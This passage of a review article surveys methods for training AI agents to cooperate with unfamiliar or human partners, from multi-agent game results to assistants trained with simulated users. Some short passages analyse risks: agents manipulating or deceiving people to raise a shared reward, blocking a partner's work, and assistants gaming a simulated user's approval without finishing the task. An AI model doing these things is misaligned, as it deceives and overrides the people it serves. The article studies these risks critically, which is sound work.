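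With τ = 10, SRPO agents shared the work. They scored higher than IPPO agents with their training partners and kept that performance with new partners. Free-riding persisted at small values of τ and disappeared at larger values, as in the simple game.

In Tag, two chasers try to catch a runner and share the reward. SRPO scored slightly lower than IPPO in training, but it did better when the chasers met a new teammate or a new runner, where IPPO's scores fell sharply. Qu and colleagues attribute SRPO's lower training score to the theorem's assumption about how contributions add up, which Tag doesn't satisfy.

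SRPO's scores also fell less than IPPO's when the agents played with new partners in a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. This is weaker evidence that risk aversion helps, because both methods used an entropy weight of only 0.001, and other work has found that IPPO needs a far higher weight to cope with new partners in Hanabi.

In the last test, small language models worked on school mathematics problems in pairs. Each model first answered alone. In two further rounds, it read both answers and revised its own. The table gives the share of problems that both models in a pair answered correctly in the final round.

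| Pair of models (billions of parameters) | IPPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.605 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.651 | 0.686 |
| 0.5 and 4 | 0.846 | 0.873 |
| 0.6 and 3 | 0.573 | 0.616 |
| 0.6 and 4 | 0.711 | 0.848 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.709 | 0.732 |

SRPO did better in every pair, but the table gives no margins of error, and most of the gains are 2 to 4 percentage points. During training, the models had to handle misleading answers from an adversary, and SRPO's final accuracy was slightly lower than IPPO's. Accuracy before the discussion was about the same for both methods, which suggests that SRPO changed how the models used each other's answers rather than how well they solved problems alone.

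Qu and colleagues also paired each trained model with an untrained one, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and measured only the trained model's accuracy. This pairing imitates an unreliable partner better than the first comparison, in which both models had learned by the same method. SRPO raised that accuracy from 0.587 to 0.671 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 0.552 to 0.632 for the 3-billion-parameter one. The other two models gained less than 3 percentage points.

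Qu and colleagues did not test with human partners or human proxies, and they name collaboration between people and AI as future work. A person may also depart from expected play in ways that the penalty makes the imagined partner avoid. Real Overcooked players waited on about half of all steps. If the training partner waits on one step in 1,000, the penalty for imagining one that waits half the time is about 0.28 points per step at τ = 10. The imagined partner will therefore wait this often only where waiting does at least that much harm, so the agent may get little practice with slow people.

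### Can more entropy do the same?

Adding an entropy term to the training objective is simpler than training an adversary. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that if the entropy weight is high enough, gradual improvement from any starting point leads to the same pair of policies. These policies treat interchangeable options alike, so they contain no arbitrary conventions. The proof assumes a separate parameter for every possible choice and exact calculation of each improvement, and neither assumption holds for large neural networks.

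Their simplest example is a game with three actions. Two players score 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. They score 1 if either chooses the third. With little entropy, a pair settles on the first or second action, and players from different pairs average 0. With an entropy weight of 1.2 or more, every pair in the experiment favoured the third action. After training, the players always take their most probable action, so any two of them score 1.

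The same method works well in full Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25. The table gives IPPO's average scores with training partners and with agents from other training runs. The higher entropy weight is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Training partners, weight 0.01 | New partners, weight 0.01 | Training partners, higher weight | New partners, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
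| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

In the standard Overcooked kitchens, scores with new partners could keep rising as the entropy weight increased to 0.5, while earlier work had used weights of at most 0.1. Forkel and colleagues did not test their agents with people either.

High entropy fails when a good plan needs a reliable partner. In another of their games, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can give up points to show it to Bob, or stop the game and take 1 point. If the game continues, Bob guesses the pet, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. When showing the pet takes away 3 points, enough entropy leads different pairs to the safe plan of showing it, which earns 7. When it takes away 8, showing the pet would still earn 2, but the entropy needed to prevent arbitrary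 signals makes Bob so unreliable during training that Alice learns to stop the game instead. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap in performance between familiar and new partners closed only when entropy was so high that the agents could barely learn.

Entropy can also remove free-riding in simple cases. In the game with a cooperation cost of 0.4, raising ε from 0.2 to just above 0.25 eliminates the unequal equilibria without any risk aversion. Both players then collaborate about 55% of the time, and if each always takes its more probable action after training, both always collaborate. But when Qu and colleagues varied the entropy weight in their kitchen grid and in Tag, IPPO still did badly with new partners. They do not mention removing the randomness after training, which greatly improved scores in Hanabi and Overcooked. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using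 entropy alone than against Forkel and colleagues' full method.

### Keeping the adversary rational

Adversarial training can also limit sabotage without keeping the partner close to a particular policy. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) study why ordinary adversarial training fails in cooperative games in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. An adversary trained to lower the team's score can do so by not doing its part, which teaches the agent nothing about working with a real partner.

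Their remedy requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to some possible partner. To ensure this, the program trains the adversary to score well in a modified game. It chooses that game's other player so that the adversary learns behaviour that exposes the agent's weaknesses. This uses opponent shaping (influencing what another learner learns).

The rationality rule and the KL penalty exclude different partners. A cook who always walks anticlockwise is a good partner for someone who does the same, so the rationality rule allows this cook even if the agent's usual partner always goes clockwise. The KL penalty heavily penalizes such a complete change of direction. But a cook who occasionally drops an onion in the wrong place may not be a best response to any partner, so the rationality rule may exclude this cook, while the KL penalty can allow the mistake with only a small penalty.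 The rationality rule is therefore better suited to preparing an agent for unfamiliar conventions, and the KL penalty to preparing it for a familiar partner who sometimes makes mistakes.

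## Partners who ignore advice, learn, or can be influenced

An adversary used in training can surprise the agent, but the agent gains nothing by teaching it. Human partners, however, may ignore the agent's advice, learn from its actions, or change their behaviour in response. With such partners, the agent can sometimes try to eliminate a mistake instead of treating it as fixed.

### Advice that people follow only sometimes

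Many systems only make recommendations, and a person decides what to do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations, lowering profitability by about 6%. They model such people with one number, θ, the adherence level. At each step the person follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise keeps to an old habit. If A is the recommended policy and B is the habit, the person's actual policy is

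H = θA + (1 − θ)B

Suppose an agent can recommend a two-step plan that earns 10 points if the person follows both steps, or a one-step plan that earns 6 if the person follows it. Any other outcome earns nothing. If the person follows each step independently with probability θ, the two-step plan earns 10θ² points on average and the one-step plan earns 6θ. The plans are equal at θ = 0.6. The two-step plan is better at θ = 0.8, where it averages 6.4 points to 4.8, but worse at θ = 0.5, where it averages 2.5 to 3.

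This calculation assumes that the person decides separately at each step whether to follow the agent's advice. If the person instead decides once, at the start, whether to trust the agent, the plans are worth 10θ and 6θ, so the longer plan is better whenever θ is above zero. Two people who ignore the same share of advice can therefore need different recommendations.

Advice that people follow only partly can also be worse than none. In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, the recommended route passes through an unfamiliar state, such as a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. The route pays slightly more than the old one, but the doctor's habit in the new state is a bad one. With a discount factor of 0.5, the old habit is worth 0.50 and the recommended policy 0.55, while a doctor with adherence θ gets

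0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95)

At θ = 0.9 this is 0.455, so a doctor who follows nine recommendations in ten does worse than one who gets no advice. The loss can become arbitrarily large as the discount factor approaches 1.

When people sometimes ignore advice, the designer can treat their adherence as part of the environment, so that a recommended action takes effect only with probability θ, and then plan as usual. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if the designer knows only a lower bound on θ, planning for that bound gives the best guaranteed result.

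The model doesn't include people's reasons for overriding advice, and some have good ones. Workers in Alibaba's warehouses sometimes packed orders in smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended, because the algorithm didn't account for items that fold. Following advice at random can't produce this kind of benefit in a single decision. If a person is right 70% of the time and the agent 80%, someone who follows half the advice at random is right 75% of the time. To beat both, the person has to learn to follow the advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

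### Learning when to trust the agent

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 74 studies of people working with AI on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found that few gave people much chance to learn. The typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 told participants the right answer after each case.

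The table compares the combination with its better member, in standard deviations. A positive number means that the combination did better.

| Studies | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), which announced the study's publication in a journal, emphasises the last row. That row's interval includes zero, so it is not clear that these teams beat their better member. There is stronger evidence that feedback is associated with better results when the AI explains itself, with an estimated difference of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). One plausible reason is that an explanation makes advice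 more persuasive whether or not the advice is correct, and people can find out whether it was correct only if they see the outcome.

None of the 74 studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with data for each trial, where people came to agree with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

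Feedback on accuracy may not be enough if the advice adds nothing new. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a November 2026 WebWire press release, describes an MIT finding that even a very capable assistant can make people less accurate if they don't realise it is repeating what they already know.

### A robot that fails on purpose

An agent can also choose its actions to teach its partner. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a person and a robot clearing a table together over three rounds. The person doesn't know that the robot may knock a bin off the table, or that it can't lift the far bottle while there is water in it. Both players score a point for each object that ends up in a bin.

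| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person only clears cups. Each time the robot tries an action, the person learns the best response to it with probability α, but learns nothing about the robot's other actions. With α = 0.9, going for both bottles every round earns an average of 0, 3.6 and 3.96 in the three rounds, for a total of 7.56. Always taking the nearest bottle earns 6.78, and doing nothing earns 6. The robot should therefore go for both bottles from the start, even though this is certain to fail in the first round.

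With only two rounds, the totals are 3.6, 3.8 and 4, and the robot should do nothing. Three rounds are also too few if α is below about 0.63. Teaching gives up some reward early to gain more later, so it is worthwhile only if there are enough rounds and the partner learns quickly enough.

Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this robot with one that expected people to learn everything from any single action. The second robot took the nearest bottle first, because that lost less reward, and then went for both. But a person who has only seen a bin fall has no reason to empty a bottle. If people learn about one action at a time, this plan gets a reward of 4.6.

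In a trial with 60 people, the robot with the one-action-at-a-time model earned 42% more than the other. It earned 52% more in a version where the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and told the robot whether they had learned. People learned more slowly than the model predicted. After the first failure, 73% of participants emptied the bottle, compared with a predicted 90%, though all did so by the third round. Neither robot could tell people that it couldn't lift a full bottle, which would have been less wasteful than failing to lift it.

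### When both sides learn

In that trial, only the person was learning. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) let a person and an agent learn at the same time. The pair had to tilt a tray on a robot arm to roll a ball past a barrier and into a hole. The person controlled one axis of tilt and the agent controlled the other, so neither could succeed alone.

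Seven people each practised with a copy of the same partly trained agent for 80 trials of at most 40 seconds. Three then did consistently well with the agent they had trained, and two did badly. Poor skill doesn't fully explain the failures, because one of those two did as well as anyone in the study when paired with an agent somebody else had trained.

People generally scored higher with agents that behaved like their own. This resembles the conventions of self-play, except that one partner is a person. Early luck probably matters too. In a pilot with ten people, those who ended up with poor agents had reached the hole at most once in the first 500 steps, and the agent earned a positive reward only for reaching it. Shafti and colleagues had no group practising with an unchanging agent, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the people and how much from the agent.

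### Finding out what the partner wants

So far the agent has known the reward. If only the person knows it, the agent can use its own actions as experiments. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, gave simulated players a 7 × 7 maze with three prizes in it. One player moves a cart and knows where the prizes are. The other doesn't, but can unlock two doors at every step. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour.)

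The helper commits to a policy for the doors, and the mover sees that policy and responds Boltzmann-rationally. If the helper leaves only one corridor open, the mover goes down it wherever the prizes are, so the helper learns little. The helper learns more by leaving a fork open. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be on the left or right, the correct turn is worth 0.2 more than the wrong one, and β = 10. If the mover turns left, the probability that the prize is on the left rises from 50% to 88%.

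The helper uses Bayes' rule to estimate the reward and β jointly, then chooses the doors for the next game. In the experiments, it estimated the reward much better than a program that watched repeated games with one fixed set of doors. Kleine Büning and colleagues also prove that one well-chosen maze is enough to identify the reward, up to its scale and an added constant, if the mover plays perfectly and the helper can alter the maze in any way.

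The same idea could help an agent find out whether a cook fetches tomatoes out of habit or by preference, by blocking the usual path and watching what the cook does. But this test hinders the cook, and the method assumes that the partner knows the agent's policy in advance, which is a strong assumption for a human partner.

### Someone who gives up too soon

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) is about people who have a goal but don't reach it, such as a patient who skips physical therapy for an injured shoulder because the benefit seems too far off or the exercises feel too unpleasant. The agent can only change how the choice looks to the patient, since it can't do the exercises itself.

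The task is a chain of states that ends at the goal. At each state the person either makes an effort, which may move them one step along, or skips it and risks slipping back or quitting. If every effort succeeds, a goal worth G that is k efforts away has a value now of

γᵏG − c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

where c is how costly each effort feels and γ is the person's own discount factor. A low γ makes them short-sighted. The table takes G = 10, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, and assumes for simplicity that giving up is worth nothing, so the person carries on only when the value is above zero. The agent can either halve c or raise γ to 0.9.

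| Efforts left | No help | Effort feels half as costly | Longer horizon | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 8.00 | None needed |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 6.20 | None needed |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.38 | 4.58 | Whichever is cheaper |
| 4 | −1.25 | −0.31 | 3.12 | Longer horizon |
| 5 | −1.63 | −0.66 | 1.81 | Longer horizon |
| 6 | −1.81 | −0.83 | 0.63 | Longer horizon |
| 7 | −1.91 | −0.91 | −0.43 | Neither works |

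Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best plan has up to three stages, always in the same order. The agent holds back while help would be useless or not worthwhile, then intervenes, then stops once the person needs no help. Each intervention lasts only one step, so a person who starts six efforts away from the goal needs four in a row. An app might lengthen someone's horizon by asking them to imagine a future event vividly, or make effort feel less burdensome by offering a badge or cash.

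The right plan differs a lot between people. For one very short-sighted simulated patient who found the exercises very unpleasant, the agent should intervene only when the patient is one step from the goal, by lengthening the patient's planning horizon. For an equally short-sighted patient who minded the exercises less, it should intervene from the beginning, by making the effort feel smaller.

Because the chain has few unknown numbers, the agent can fit it to a new person quickly. When simulated people's choices were slightly random, the agent that used the chain scored −7.2 by the sixth attempt, compared with −16.0 for the best alternative. With more randomness, its advantage disappeared (−24.3 against −23.4). No real people took part. The model also leaves out learning and habituation, so it assumes that the tenth badge has the same effect as the first.

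### A coach that steps back

A partner who lacks skill may need practice more than encouragement, and an agent that prevents every failure can deprive them of that practice. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the coach a different objective from the learner's. The learner wants a good score now, while the coach values a situation by the total reward the learner could expect if the coach stopped helping at that moment.

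They applied this to flying a racing drone through gates in a simulator. The drone carries out the command

λ × (expert's command) + (1 − λ) × (learner's command)

and the coach chooses λ separately for each control, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full control). It trained with simulated Boltzmann learners whose β rises with skill. After each success or failure, the simulated learner's skill may change. Wang and colleagues chose the probabilities so that success helps beginners most, while failure teaches skilled learners more than it teaches beginners. In training, the coach's reward is simply the learner's gain in skill. With real people, it estimates skill from how quickly they pass each gate.

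Thirty-three people each trained for about 40 minutes with one of three coaches. One baseline coach reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and the other made the smallest corrections needed to keep the drone safe and on course. The table compares participants' unaided flying before and after training.

| Coach | Lap time | p | Failures per lap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards later skill | −27.9% | 0.005 | −3.52 | < 0.001 |
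| Fixed schedule | −11.3% | 0.21 | −2.00 | 0.027 |
| Smallest corrections | −6.2% | 0.62 | −1.11 | 0.38 |

The paper's abstract describes the gains over the other coaches as significant, but the p-values in direct comparisons were between 0.09 and 0.16. With 11 people per group, the results are only promising. Nobody practised without a coach, so part of the 27.9% improvement may come simply from practising for 15 laps.

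### Adapt, correct or steer

An agent whose partner keeps making the same mistake can work around it, help the partner stop, or change the partner's behavior without the partner understanding why. The researchers above disagree about which an agent should aim for, partly because they define success differently.

Adapting to the partner is the safer choice in a short encounter, as in the example of the robot with two rounds left. The agent also doesn't have to know whether the partner is mistaken or wants something else. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take this approach. They fit the advice to how likely the person is to follow it and don't try to make them follow it more often.

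Correcting a partner's mistakes, rather than working around them, can help the person after the game ends. A team reward favours teaching only if it raises the score before the last round, and it doesn't count anything the person does better afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had an AI chatbot, but after about ten minutes of help they did worse alone and gave up more often than people who had never used it. A chatbot that supplies answers differs from a cook who works around a novice, but both can leave the person with less practice.

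An agent trained on longer-term rewards may still try to teach people who don't want to be taught. A drone pilot who has signed up for coaching has agreed to some failures, but someone making soup for fun has not, and would be annoyed by an agent that keeps "correcting" their preference for tomatoes.

A more serious worry about steering is that training an agent on reward alone does not favor honest influence. Suppose half the cooks who fetch tomatoes are mistaken about the points, and the other half just like tomato soup. Telling everyone the true values moves only the mistaken half to onions. Falsely telling them that tomato soup is worth nothing, or standing in front of the tomatoes, might also move some of the others. If onion soup scores more and these options take the same effort, the shared reward J is highest for whichever option moves the most cooks, because J is the same whether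 a cook who switches was informed, deceived or blocked.

Nofshin and colleagues recognise the danger, and write that designers must make sure the agent doesn't manipulate people, that it should help only those who already have a long-term goal, and that it must not change that goal. Requiring an existing goal excludes the tomato lover, who never wanted the highest score. The requirement is less helpful for a patient who wanted a working shoulder but now finds the exercises too painful. That patient may be short-sighted, or may have learned something about the exercises that makes quitting sensible. The agent loses reward when the patient quits in either case, so it will press both kinds of patient to continue.

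A stricter rule would allow an agent to influence people only by giving them true information or openly offering them something. This would allow the robot's failed attempt to lift the bottle, because the robot really couldn't lift it, and it would also allow a badge. A designer could enforce part of this rule by removing false messages from the agent's options. Blocking the way to the tomatoes is harder to rule out, because the agent needs the same steps for cooking.

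## Assistants trained with simulated users

An assistant often doesn't know what the person it is helping wants. For example, someone who asks for help with an article has a rough idea of the finished piece, and the assistant has to infer that idea from an incomplete request. To train an assistant to do this, a designer needs a simulated user that has a goal and reveals it much as real people do.

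### Building an unknown house

An assistance game is a common-payoff game in which only the person knows the reward at the start. Each game begins with a random goal g, and both players try to maximize

J(A, H) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ; g) ]

The person's policy H can depend on the goal g, while the agent's policy A can depend only on what has happened so far. The robot that had to guess the recipe was playing a small game of this kind. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of possible goals from fewer than 20 in earlier work to more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

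Their game uses a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, and the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. Let d(s, g) be the smallest number of blocks that the players must place or break to turn the current structure s into the house g. A step that changes the structure from s to s′ earns

R = d(s, g) − d(s′, g)

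A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If a block is right with probability p, placing it earns 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half.

Proximal policy optimization, the standard training method, worked poorly. Early in training, nearly all the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing before it had learned to predict houses. The best version trained this way built 7% of the house. It was rewarded only for the blocks it placed itself, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

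AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go through self-play and tree search. A network with memory produces four outputs: probabilities for the assistant's next action, an estimate of future reward, probabilities for the type of block at each location in the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next action. Before each move, the program uses them to simulate what might happen:

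1. It explores the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(a) + c × A(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)). Q(a) is the average result of a so far, A(a) is the network's probability for a, N(a) is how often the search has tried a, N is the number of tries for all actions together, and c sets how much to explore.
2. It draws the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the next state and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses that the network considers possible.
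4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a sequence that it has not explored, adds the network's estimate of future reward there, and updates Q along the path.
5. After many simulations, it favours the action that it explored most.

The search results then become training targets for the network's action probabilities. During training, the program also has the true blueprint and the person's actual moves, so it can correct the network's other predictions. With a simulated builder cloned from recordings, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's placing and breaking actions from 200 to 158. After training, it did just as well without the search.

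### Which simulated builder?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the builder. Two learned only from reward, one with an entropy bonus that made it roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three were behaviour-cloned from 18 recorded sessions with five people. The people built alone in half the sessions and with an experienced helper in the other half. The last three models combined a clone with tree search, much like the simulated Hanabi players. The table includes both reward-based models and, of the other six, only those that used all the recordings.

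| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, entropy bonus | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 95% |

The clone predicted single actions slightly better, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Adding search brought its speed close to people's. The researchers trained an assistant with each builder and tested each assistant with all eight builders. The builders that combined cloning and search produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-only builders produced the worst.

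Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person broke one misplaced block, it would break others like it. The imitating assistant was a weak comparison, though, because it learned from only nine sessions of expert help. People also tried only the assistant trained with one of the eight simulated builders, so the ranking of builders is based on simulation.

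People can make a goal easier to infer by choosing actions that reveal it, as the teachers in the recipe experiment did. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of assistance games in which one such action is enough to reveal the goal, after which the rest of the game is easy to solve exactly. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) presents a method that teaches a coding assistant to complete only predictable text, leaving the decisions to the programmer, so the assistant doesn't need to infer the goal.

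### Rewarding a question for what comes later

In conversation, an assistant can simply ask. But language models usually learn from ratings of single replies, which favour a complete-looking answer over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward each reply for the conversation it leads to. If m is the reply and g the user's goal, the reward is

E[ task score + engagement − min(λ × length, 1) ]

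where the average runs over possible continuations of the conversation after m. The task score measures how well the result meets g, another language model rates engagement, and λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write a lot.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user in the continuations. They gave it the goal and told it to role-play a person with typical user behaviours, writing in the style of the earlier messages. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance of quality and cost.

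One simulated user asked for code to split a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote code that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user did not want. The trained model first asked about such choices, and its code then passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the original model's reply higher, but the reward that accounted for later turns gave the trained model's questions a much higher score.

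Training on coding conversations also changed how the model handled questions about written passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%, so it had partly learned to ask more often in general.

In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Prompting the original model to ask questions worked less well, and users of that version took the longest. One participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained that it asked for information they had already given. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains models to write notes on a simulated user's preferences so that the user doesn't have to repeat them in the next session.

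The value of a question depends on how often the user answers correctly. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and serving the right one earns 10 points and the wrong one nothing. Guessing is worth 5 points on average. Asking first is worth 9 if the user's answer is right 90% of the time, but only 6 if a confused user's answer is right 60% of the time, before a deduction for the user's time in both cases. An assistant trained with users who always answer clearly will therefore ask too many questions of people who don't. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has an assistant estimate the value of a question this way, and deliberately gives it a model of the user that differs from the simulated user in the tests.

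### Too polite and too complete

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulated users differ from real ones. They had 451 people and 31 language models act as customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, with the same AI agent serving them. The tasks came from τ-bench, a standard test whose τ is unrelated to risk aversion.

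| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A person might start by saying that they need help with a return, while a simulated customer also gives a full name, an email address, the order number and the date. When something goes wrong, people are more likely to complain, while language models playing the user are more likely to politely suggest trying something else. However, GPT-4o sounded less certain than people did, so simulated users are not clearer in every respect.

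For each behaviour, Zhou and colleagues scored similarity as

100 × 2 × min(M, P) / (M + P)

where M is the model's rate and P is people's. GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48. Combining such scores with task outcomes and users' ratings, the best simulated user reached 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The participants were playing a role, and real customers with their own money at stake may be harder to work with. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap, with success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% with three newer simulated users. They give the same 63.6% for people but name a newer agent, GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.2. If they reused the earlier results with people, a better agent could explain part of the larger gap.

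Prompting a model to behave more like a person does not reliably make it a better simulated user. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to one model's prompt, some of its behaviours moved closer to people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated users in coding and writing, and began to narrow it by combining pairs of simulated users with complementary behaviour.

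Agreeable simulated users cause another problem when they also supply the reward. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent seemed were too high by 55% of the rating scale. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an assistant can learn to win a simulated user's approval without completing the task, much as the bridge program learned to exploit its model of the opponents.

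### Learning from users who write like people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether realism in the simulated user helps. They trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. Three of these users were role-playing language models. The fourth was the same model after further training on real people's messages to chatbots.

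The first results column below shows how often each assistant beat the untrained one on 1,024 tasks from real conversations. The other two columns show each assistant's score out of 100 when it talked with the plain role-player and with the simulated user trained on real messages.

| User in training | Wins over untrained | With role-player | With user trained on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
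| Plain role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with a real first message | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with personas, such as an impatient user | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Trained on real messages | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The four assistants look almost equally good with the role-player, so testing them only with that user would hide the difference. Using larger models as role-players did not clearly improve results, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. The benefit was greatest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

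The difference also appeared when 283 people chose between two assistants' replies at every turn of a writing task. They preferred the assistant trained with the plain role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the realistic user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. Both margins were significant.

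This result seems to conflict with CollabLLM, whose role-played user produced an assistant that people preferred. The two projects used different models and rewards, so the simulated user may not explain the difference. CollabLLM's participants also rated whole conversations, while Suh and colleagues asked people to pick the better reply at each turn, which can penalize a question whose benefit comes later. The 2026 result is still the better evidence on realism, because only the simulated user changed.

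### Making users difficult on purpose

If ordinary role-players are too easy to work with, a designer can deliberately make them more difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes users who request services that don't exist, go off topic, lose patience or leave sentences unfinished. *UserSWE* (2026) simulates programmers who describe a bug vaguely or blame the wrong cause, and who vary in how stubbornly they defend their diagnosis. Both projects use these simulated users mainly to test agents.

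Training with simulated users is less straightforward. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made users harder to understand by giving each sentence of their replies up to a 40% chance of being replaced with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated user still had all the information but no indication that the assistant had missed any of it. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model on customer-service and booking tasks.

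| Training | Service, all heard | Service, 40% lost | Booking, all heard | Booking, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clear user | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary, 40% lost | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| STAGPO, 40% lost | 51.0% | 42.7% | 87.1% | 81.5% |

Practice with the difficult user did not make the assistant better with that user. Prompting the assistant to ask more made it ask five times as often after a loss, but its success rate barely changed.

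Bao and colleagues blame the way ordinary training assigns credit. The program tries each task several times and gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, based on whether that conversation ended better than average. A turn that asks again for a lost date then gets no more credit than one that repeats a failed search. In their method, STAGPO, the assistant first writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. The program finds turns from different attempts where these notes describe the same situation, and adds

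(result after this turn − average result in this situation) / spread of results on the task

to the turn's credit. If several attempts lost the date and the ones that asked again ended better, asking gets the extra credit. The booking score rose by 6.7 points over ordinary training with the same user. This is encouraging but not decisive, because three runs of a single ordinary configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, and STAGPO also began with a short round of supervised training that the ordinary method lacked.

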